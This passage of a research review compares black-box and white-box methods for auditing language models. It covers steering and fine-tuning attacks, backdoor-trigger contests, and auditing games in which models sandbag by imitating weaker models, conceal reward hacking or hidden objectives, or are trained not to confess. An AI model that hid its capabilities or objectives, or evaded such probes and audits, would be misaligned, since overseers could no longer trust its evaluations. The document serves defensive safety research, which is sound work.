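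Their argument for latent attacks has held up better. They reasoned that some failures are easier to find inside a model, where it represents concepts more abstractly than in its input. Their evidence that resistance to latent attacks implies resistance to ordinary ones came from vision models, and the 65-model comparison added evidence from language models, with the exceptions already described. Because Casper is an author of both papers, the institute's private attack is a particularly useful check.

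Third, Casper and colleagues warned that safety training often leaves dormant harmful abilities that a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning can bring out. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defenses. It ran nine tampering attacks on each model, with 40 settings per attack. Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack.

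The team counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that much may agree to every request without being able to help, so its compliance is weak evidence of what the original model could do.

The *TamperBench* results strongly support the claim about dormant abilities, but they also show a weakness of tampering as a test. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all failed almost completely, with worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, so the test gives a developer little help in judging which of two such models will better withstand users' prompts.

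### Internal states that no prompt produces

The main objection to tampering is that it may draw out behavior that no prompt would trigger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* values black-box audits because they reflect how a model is ordinarily used, and a tester who alters the model loses that advantage.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering a model almost surely puts it in an internal state that no prompt could produce. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length can receive only finitely many prompts. The states those prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space, so shifting one of them by a steering vector will almost surely not land on another. The proof covers random vectors and the averaged differences that testers normally use. Even a vector built to match a prompt-produced state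 at one token will almost surely fail to match one at the next.

They checked this on three small models with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It recovered the prompt from normal activations every time but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they picked the nearest real tokens instead, they mostly got the original request back, and the model responded to it normally.

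The theorem is not enough to support the objection, because it covers only exact matches between prompted and steered activations. Even a shift too small to change any word of the reply would have no exactly matching prompt. A behavior can also have more than one internal cause, as another experiment by Mishra and colleagues illustrates. When the prompt included 32 or more examples of harmful answers, the model began to comply, yet its activations moved further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state.

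Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give some reason to think that steered states partly resemble those produced by real text. They found that activations from real text sit in distinct regions, and that a model's later layers pull artificial activations toward such regions. In Llama 3 8B, refusals occupy one region and compliant replies another, and steering moves activations between them. Moving one token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They did not look for prompts with the same effect.

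Embedding attacks have a similar difficulty. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that attack vectors consistently stopped working when each was replaced with the nearest real token, because that token was too far from the original vector. This rules out one simple way of turning a vector into text, though quite different text might still work.

### How large the gap is

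Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a simple attack that fixes the first word of the reply. They call this attack black-box, although it is a form of prefilling. The table shows four of their seven models. They tested both attacks on 572 harmful requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which may overstate the success rates of both.

| Model | Plain request | First word fixed | Steering |
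|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On five of the seven models, the two attacks came within seven points of each other. The 91-point gap on the last model probably came mostly from the choice of prompt attack, so it does not prove that steering can reveal failures no user could cause. Fixing one word is a weak attack, and stronger attacks had already broken a Llama 3 8B model with the same kind of defense. Li and colleagues' human testers, for example, usually succeeded through an ordinary chat window.

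The history of Circuit Breakers is similar. GCG nearly always failed against it, but the improved embedding attack and prompts from Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker both reached 100% success. These studies used different requests and judges, so their success rates shouldn't be subtracted from one another, but the tampering results were a better guide than GCG to what a capable attacker could do. However, the same embedding attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models. A test that predicts total failure for every model will be right whenever a defense fails, so this case is only limited evidence that the embedding attack can identify weak defenses.

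For the unlearned models, the gap between prompt attacks and tampering may well be real. With representation rerouting, accuracy reached 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under tampering. Fine-tuning may repair a connection that no prompt could restore, or the short prompt searches may have missed a prompt that would have worked. We can't tell which from the published numbers.

### What a loose bound is good for

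Even a loose upper estimate is useful alongside the lower bound from prompts. If both are low, the tester has better evidence of safety than failed prompts alone provide. If they are far apart, the tester knows that the ability exists and that it is worth searching further.

White-box tests can point to problems that black-box tests then confirm. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) audited models for bias by steering them along a direction associated with gender while they made credit and judicial decisions. Steering substantially changed the decisions of most models, although standard tests that changed the wording of the input often found little bias. A different black-box test, which added masculine or feminine names to the input, then revealed bias that the standard tests had missed.

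The objection about unreachable states no longer applies when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then tamper with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before such a release. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open model gpt-oss, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology tasks with web browsing and in hacking competitions. The tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas, and this contributed to the decision to release. The estimate covers only what OpenAI's own training could achieve, and someone with better data or more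 computing power might make the model more capable.

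## Contests in which teams look for planted faults

Most of the comparisons so far started from a behavior that the tester had already named. It is harder to measure how well testers discover a fault that nobody has named, because a tester who finds nothing in an ordinary model may have missed something or may be right. Some researchers solve this by training a model to have a known flaw, giving it to testers who don't know what the flaw is, and checking the testers' answers against it. The flawed model is called a model organism, and the contest is called an auditing game. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

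### Why a rare trigger should be hardest to find from outputs

A backdoor is the extreme case. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on detecting backdoors, describe a model with a secret trigger T as

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the prompt x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

where p_b is the model's ordinary behavior and p_t is the planted one. An attacker model like the one in PAIR can improve its prompts because some refusals are closer to compliance than others. With a backdoor, every prompt that lacks the trigger gets an ordinary reply, so a failed attempt gives no hint about what to try next. The tester can only guess. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and a tester sending a million prompts a second would need a billion years to try them all. The weights, however, must encode the trigger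 in some form, so a tester who can read them may find traces of it without ever setting it off.

Real triggers are less exact than this definition. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and tested random subsets of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single one of these tokens activated the backdoor about half the time, so a tester could probably have found it by trying the vocabulary one token at a time. The backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B also activated often, especially with three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Searching with only a model's outputs is therefore harder when training has tied the behavior more tightly to the exact trigger.

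### Four teams and one hidden objective

Several later games follow one that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored instead of answering well, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted faults.

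The game shows that people can discover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped. A team can find a planted fault by reading the training data, so a team that has both the data and the weights might succeed without using the weights. To measure the effect of each, organizers would have to give some teams only the weights, some only the data, and some neither.

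They would also need more than four teams. If access made no difference and all four teams were equally skilled, each would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. More evidence of this kind is hard to collect because, as *AuditBench* points out, human games need available auditors and can't be repeated once the auditors know the answer.

### Telling deliberate underperformance from honest weakness

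The game that Marks and colleagues ran had no honest models, so it didn't test whether auditors would raise false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included honest models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by answering badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team from the institute, the auditors, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

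The auditors had the weights but no information about how the red team had trained the models, so any success would come from access to the models rather than to training data. They also had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they knew to be honest. In the first phase they could spend 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but could not compute gradients or train anything. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger. To win, they had to assign at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every honest model.

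| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges that use tools | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

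The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. Even their success on Oak in the first phase was partly luck, because they were more suspicious of its common-sense reasoning (92%) than of the hacking challenges it was failing on purpose (75%). Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities to meet the conditions for winning.

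Reading transcripts failed because Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, had learned to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one. It made the same mistakes as a real, weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in them. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They were suspicious of Yew, although it behaved exactly like the model they had been told to trust, because they had expected it to be more capable and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

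Prompting also misled them. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, expecting a sandbagger's scores to jump when a prompt got past its training. But some honest models' scores rose about as much as the sandbaggers' scores or more, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. In an earlier practice game, the same kinds of methods had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms, but the red team had made little effort to deceive. It had created its sandbaggers by training on answers from a model instructed to underperform, which left some obviously intentional mistakes.

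The white-box method in the first phase was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The auditors trained their probes to distinguish activations recorded while a model played an honest character from those recorded while it played a dishonest one. The probes gave high scores to Cedar on many of the tasks, more consistently than to any other model. Cedar was the right answer, but the auditors didn't trust the result because they couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else.

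The auditors had reason to doubt the probes. Baobab's double negatives set them off, as the red team had intended. Oak's probe didn't respond even when the auditors told the model to underperform. Maple looked deceptive only because the auditors had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. After the game, the effect disappeared with a larger set.

The rules also favored the probes. The red team could train its models to defeat black-box monitors like those the auditors might use, but it wasn't allowed to train them against white-box detectors. It could only add behaviors it guessed would confuse a probe. The finding that probes did better than transcripts and prompts therefore applies to models whose makers haven't trained them against probes.

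Fine-tuning added the most. For each task, the auditors took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. This raised Cedar's scores above those its password unlocked, and the improvement on each task roughly matched how much Cedar had been holding back. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on tasks with tools. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 35 points, compared with 13 from using its password.

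Fine-tuning removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected sandbagging, because a model can also improve by learning something. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. Training on one task and testing on another exposed Cedar but not Oak, which sandbagged too selectively. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests revealed nothing.

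Fine-tuning was the most useful method in this game, and it doesn't strictly require access to the model's internals. The final game had one team of auditors and two sandbaggers built from the same Llama model, so the results are better evidence of how each method can fail than of how often it fails.

### Eliciting the planted output without finding the trigger

Organizers of backdoor contests usually tell entrants what the planted behavior is and ask them to find only the trigger. In the Trojan Detection track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers fine-tuned a model to write 100 harmful strings, such as damaging computer commands, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, all 100 strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

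Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, set out the two scores. For one target string, with planted triggers Y and an entrant's guesses X, the first is

Recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y)

BLEU scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The formula takes the best-matching guess for each planted trigger and averages the results. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures how closely the model's output after a guessed trigger matches the target string. The table shows both scores for the smaller model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. All the methods in the table use gradients except random sampling, which draws sentences similar to the known triggers.

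| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sampling | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not reported |

The winners of the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition could make the model write nearly every target string, but their guesses resembled the true triggers about as much as random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) gives random sampling a similarity score of 0.14, which would put the winners less than 0.03 ahead. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), report that no entrant identified the intended triggers.

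Their account suggests why full access to the weights didn't help. GCG searches for the text that makes the target string most likely, and a planted trigger may not be that text. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search from the true triggers, GCG kept only about a third of them. For the rest, changing a token or so made the target string more likely, so a search that had reached the true trigger would have left it for another text. The gradient worked well for the objective they gave it, but when they tried changing the objective to favor planted triggers, they found none that separated them from accidental ones.

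The gap between the two GCG rows shows how much the method's performance depends on tuning. The organizers had trained the models to resist standard versions of GCG and PEZ. Straznickas and colleagues adjusted GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely token of the target, where the output is most likely to go wrong. But a high REASR didn't require gradients. Maloyan and colleagues observed that even simple black-box evolutionary searches could force the targets.

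A high REASR is also weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a model. GCG had already made Vicuna write exact harmful strings that nobody had planted. An auditor who starts from a suspicious string and finds a prompt that produces it may have found a backdoor or just a successful attack. Straznickas and colleagues add that a real auditor wouldn't have the list of target strings or the known triggers, and often wouldn't have the original model.

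### Comparing models to find the trigger's words

Entrants came much closer in the 2024 backdoor contest that Andriushchenko and colleagues won with random search. Each of the five Llama 2 models had its own trigger of 5 to 15 tokens that switched off refusals (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). A separate reward model scored the replies for safety, and entrants looked for a string that would lower the score as much as possible when added to any request. The five models' scores totalled 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

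Of the 12 teams, the winner reached −33.4, or 91% of the distance between those two figures. The runner-up reached −29.7 (84%) and the third-placed team −20.4 (65%). The top two teams both compared the models' embedding tables to find the tokens that the backdoor training had shifted most. The winners used these tokens to narrow their random search.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, used the same clue to reconstruct the triggers themselves. On one model, the comparison revealed four fragments of an English phrase, and Mitka guessed the two that were missing, helped by the organizers' announcement that some triggers were readable. The reconstructed trigger lacked only the final exclamation mark. On another model, Mitka recovered the trigger exactly.

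Recovering the exact trigger didn't earn the best score. On that second model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the trigger and produced more harmful replies than the trigger did. The team used gradients to search for text that made the model's standard refusal less likely. The third-placed team also used gradients, running GCG inside a genetic algorithm, and the GCG steps produced the largest improvements. In this contest, gradients were good for finding strings with a strong effect, but comparing weights was better for finding the planted triggers.

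Rando and colleagues point out that the comparison depended on having several copies of a model that differed mainly in their backdoors, which auditors seldom have. The organizers had also made the backdoors strong by poisoning a quarter of the training examples. A later contest on code-writing models, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), again supplied the target outputs and scored entrants on recall and REASR.

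### Scanning a single model

More recent methods try to work without a list of target outputs or a second model for comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the observation that poisoned models memorize the examples used to poison them. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. The model often writes out a training example, including the trigger and planted response. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and collects the fragments that recur most often.

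The scanner then uses the model's internals to test these fragments. When a language model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In poisoned models, the words of the user's request draw very little on the trigger. For a candidate trigger of X tokens in front of a request, with N tokens altogether, the scanner computes

L_attn = β · (1 / ((N − X) · X)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

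where Āᵢⱼ is the average attention that token i of the request pays to token j of the candidate, and β sets the weight of this term. A low value is suspicious. Two more terms check whether the candidate makes the model's output more predictable and whether it changes the output substantially.

None of these steps uses gradients. The first stage doesn't need the model's internals either, since anyone who controls the prompt format and sampling settings could run it. The attention test does require white-box access. But a good part of the scanner's ability to find a trigger comes from text alone, and the simple argument about guessing leaves this out.

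The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a more variable planted fault, writing insecure code. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Detectors did far worse in the October 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government research program. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives them an area under the ROC curve below 0.6. This is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two tests used different models and backdoors, and the people who planted the faults in TrojAI didn't build the detectors.

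Other white-box methods find the subject of a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a version of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor tied to a word about deployment. The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, but none of them set off the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from Shakespeare, it pointed to role-play in archaic English. An auditor could use such leads to choose what to test next. A tester who saw only ordinary replies would have had no reason to try either subject.

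### Three very large models with hidden triggers

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that was closer to a real audit. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and didn't tell entrants what the planted behavior was. Entrants could send prompts and retrieve activations through an online service, or download the weights if they had the hardware. The contest also included a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

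About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model of Jane Street's contest. That model recited the golden ratio when a prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi, and often when it merely mentioned pi. Three people fully identified the backdoor in the first large model, which worked out the next state of the board when given a starting position in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. These counts are the firm's, as relayed by an entrant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

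The warm-up model was vulnerable to a trick that requires the weights of both the altered model and its public original. Entrants exaggerated the difference between them:

W = W_original + α · (W_altered − W_original)

With α around 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports the same result with only score access to the two models, by following the words that the altered model scored higher than the original did. Once the comparison with the original had revealed the output, zxsimon and a partner used GCG, a gradient-based search, and quickly found working triggers that contained the word "pi".

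On the large models, tushard used only the online service and changed one detail of a prompt at a time. The most consistent finding was that some harmless opening lines made the first model write a less secure password check. "Hello" and a mention of the year 2025 both did this, but a mention of 2026 did not. This effect looked like a backdoor but was unrelated to the real one. Any large model has many such quirks, and a tester who sees only behavior has little basis for distinguishing them from a planted fault.

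*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one entrant spent about a month on prompts and activations without making progress on the large models. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the original DeepSeek weights from the altered ones, extracted the main directions of change in each layer, and listed the tokens that aligned with them. In three early layers of the first model, many of these tokens contained the letter O or a dot. These characters make up a Game of Life board, and a few test prompts confirmed the behavior.

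zxsimon and the partner ran nearly the same analysis on the same model and saw a theme of clean energy, mostly in later layers. They also rented a cloud server and adapted GCG to run on all 671 billion parameters. It found strings that made the first model repeat a word endlessly. They checked that GCG couldn't find reliable triggers for their suspected outputs in the original DeepSeek model, which seemed to rule out an ordinary attack. Their answer for the first model still didn't match the one Jane Street later disclosed.

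Every entrant had the same access, so the difference between these two attempts came from judgment, luck and which layers the entrants looked at. People needed help interpreting even the right tokens. The successful entrant gave the list of tokens to Gemini, which soon suggested a strong hypothesis. When the entrant gave similar tokens to Claude and ChatGPT, neither found the pattern.

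## Automated audits with and without interpretability tools

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, but an AI agent can investigate the same model many times without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers can change its tools and measure the effect. *AuditBench* tests 12 tools this way, including five that need access to a model's internals.

### The planted behaviors and the investigator

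The researchers planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. They made four versions of each behavior, for 56 models in total.

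Two of the four versions learned the behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model in which evaluators had discovered the behavior. During the audits, every model had a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4.

Many of the models readily admitted their behavior when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated red-teamer to collect confessions and had another model rewrite them without the admission. They trained one version of each kind of model to imitate the rewritten replies with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other version with KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more effectively.

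The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always set system prompts and converse with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if a judge matched any of them to the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so the success rates don't show how many false leads an auditor would have to follow up in practice.

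### What the tools do

Three black-box tools change the format of the prompt. Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the target's reply. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message. Text completion removes the chat format, so the target continues a piece of text. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results. The agent can give the auxiliary model a hint about what to write. The remaining black-box tool supplies 50 conversations between the target and Petri, a separate auditing agent.

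Two of the white-box tools steer the target. Honesty steering uses a vector computed from the difference between the target's activations on an honest reply and a deceptive one. The agent sees the steered reply next to the normal one. Prefill steering works the same way, but its vector comes from comparing reply openings that lead to confessions with bland openings. It should push the target toward a confession without anyone writing the start of the reply.

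The other three tools translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to activations from an intermediate layer. This gives the words the model would score highest if it stopped computing there, which may include words that don't appear in its reply. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a few features, each labeled with a topic or pattern. The tool returns the labels of the strongest features, after another model has removed those about grammar and those that don't form a coherent group. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tool queries the oracle five times about each token and passes the oracle's descriptions to the agent.

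### Success rates

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of audits. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, scaffolded user sampling to 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6%. Without scaffolding, the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, so being able to change the prompt format helped only when an auxiliary model operated the tools. Honesty steering had the lowest reported rate, 22.3%.

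The value of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average of the five white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations | SFT | Within a point of chat alone | Modest gain |
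| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on the models in the last row. Those models are the closest of the four kinds to a system that has learned to misbehave from examples and to hide it well.

Averaged over all four kinds, the white-box tools do almost exactly as well as chat alone. Honesty steering lowers that average. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools averaged between 38% and 39%, slightly better than the black-box tools without scaffolding. The scaffolded tools' large lead therefore reflects the auxiliary model's help as well as the kind of access. The scaffolded tools generate new inputs on request, whereas the logit lens, the autoencoder and the oracle return readings from a fixed set of 50 prompts. A fair test of access would also give the agent an oracle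 that reads activations from 100 varied prompts, but *AuditBench* has no such tool.

Scaffolded text completion also benefits from the fact that half the models learned their behavior from documents. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may well produce similar text when given plain text to continue. Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner relies on a similar leak of training data.

### Two behaviors that chat rarely revealed

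One model expresses skepticism of AI regulation only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In audits of the version trained on documents with SFT, the agent identified this bias in one of 16 with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. The active features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

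Activation oracles did better, with 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion had 15 each. The missing clue was which subject to ask about. The model's internals contained it, but the black-box tools supplied it just as reliably. The researchers tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the tools may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents with SFT and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. The target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different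 companies. The white-box readings may have missed the behavior because they came from general questions about the model, which would not necessarily bring up a particular kind of user.

### Why useful evidence didn't always help the agent

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their outputs contained strong evidence of the planted behavior. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

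Part of the gap comes from agents not using their tools, or using them poorly. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Misleading evidence can also waste the agent's time. Under honesty steering, targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They succeeded on the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but on the model that withholds information to protect animals they succeeded in 37, compared with 60 for chat alone.

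Even accurate evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model writes programs that pass an impossible test by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder returned a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread black-box evidence. The Petri summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

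These failures are stronger evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5 and the design of the tools than about what activations contain. A stronger agent might make better use of the same readings, and *AuditBench* predicts that the gap will narrow as agents improve. Better agents would also get more out of the black-box tools, so the ranking could stay the same.

### Control of the prompt format

The three best tools don't need weights or activations, but they need control of the prompt format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study of training models to report hidden objectives, noted that Anthropic's interface accepted prefilled replies and OpenAI's didn't. Anthropic has since stopped supporting prefills on newer models. An outside auditor with ordinary access to such a model is therefore closer to the 35.5% condition than to the 58.0% one. A developer could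 close much of that gap by letting the auditor control the prompt format, without releasing weights or activations.

### Training an adapter to report hidden behavior

One later tool beat the scaffolded ones, and it requires the ability to modify the target's weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a known behavior. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each version describe its own behavior. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new model built from Llama 3.3 70B and ask the model what is unusual about it.

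On *AuditBench*, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The 53% can't be compared with the 58.0% above, probably because *AuditBench* retrained its KTO models and repeated its experiments after finding a fault in the training data.

The adapter also gave a weak signal on the two sandbagging models that the UK institute's auditors had failed to detect. It mentioned sandbagging in 33% of its responses about them, compared with 16% for *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. It didn't identify which tasks the two models were failing on purpose.

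When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behavior after training an adapter, the model reported it 22% to 26% of the time. The rate fell to between 8% and 10% when the behavior was already in the original model. This limits the method's use in real audits, because a fault could have entered at any point in training and the developer may have no clean original to start from.

### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

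An earlier comparison, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), also found that controlling the prompt format worked best. The researchers trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple code. The third answers questions as if it knows the user's gender, although nobody has stated it.

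A smaller model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the coded instruction.

With ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders usually improved the auditor's guesses. Readings from the original model mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from something the training had added. When the prompt asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. On those two secrets, the white-box tools worked better than showing the auditor the exchange alone, but not as well as prefilling and user sampling.

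A plausible explanation for the difference is that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it. A prefilled reply that stops just before the secret makes the model work out the secret to continue. White-box tools might therefore do better if the auditor first used a prompt that made the model recall the secret.

Almost no method extracted the secret word when the prompt asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language while prefilling the reply raised the success rate. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special tool.

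Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used the gender model in a harder test, with no hint about what to look for. They gave the altered and original models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and tried two methods of describing how the replies differed. In the first, a language model compared the replies and grouped recurring differences. The second passed the replies through a separate reader model and compared which features an autoencoder detected in that model's activations. The two methods performed about equally well on three pairs of models. This is not evidence against white-box access, because both methods used only the text that the tested models produced.

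Neither method found the assumption about gender. The replies never stated it explicitly, and few of the prompts gave the model a reason to. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Prefilling had a high success rate on the same kind of model, but that depended on knowing to ask about the user, so the result does not show that prefilling would have found the assumption without that knowledge.

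### When a model's own explanation is wrong

Prefilling works when a model will describe its behavior truthfully once it is kept from denying it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the description is missing or false. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain the rule accurately, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts.

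An auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten of the target model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then wrote the rule it inferred. Another model applied that rule to new cases. The table shows how often its decisions matched the target's. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
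|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Explanation drawn out by prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
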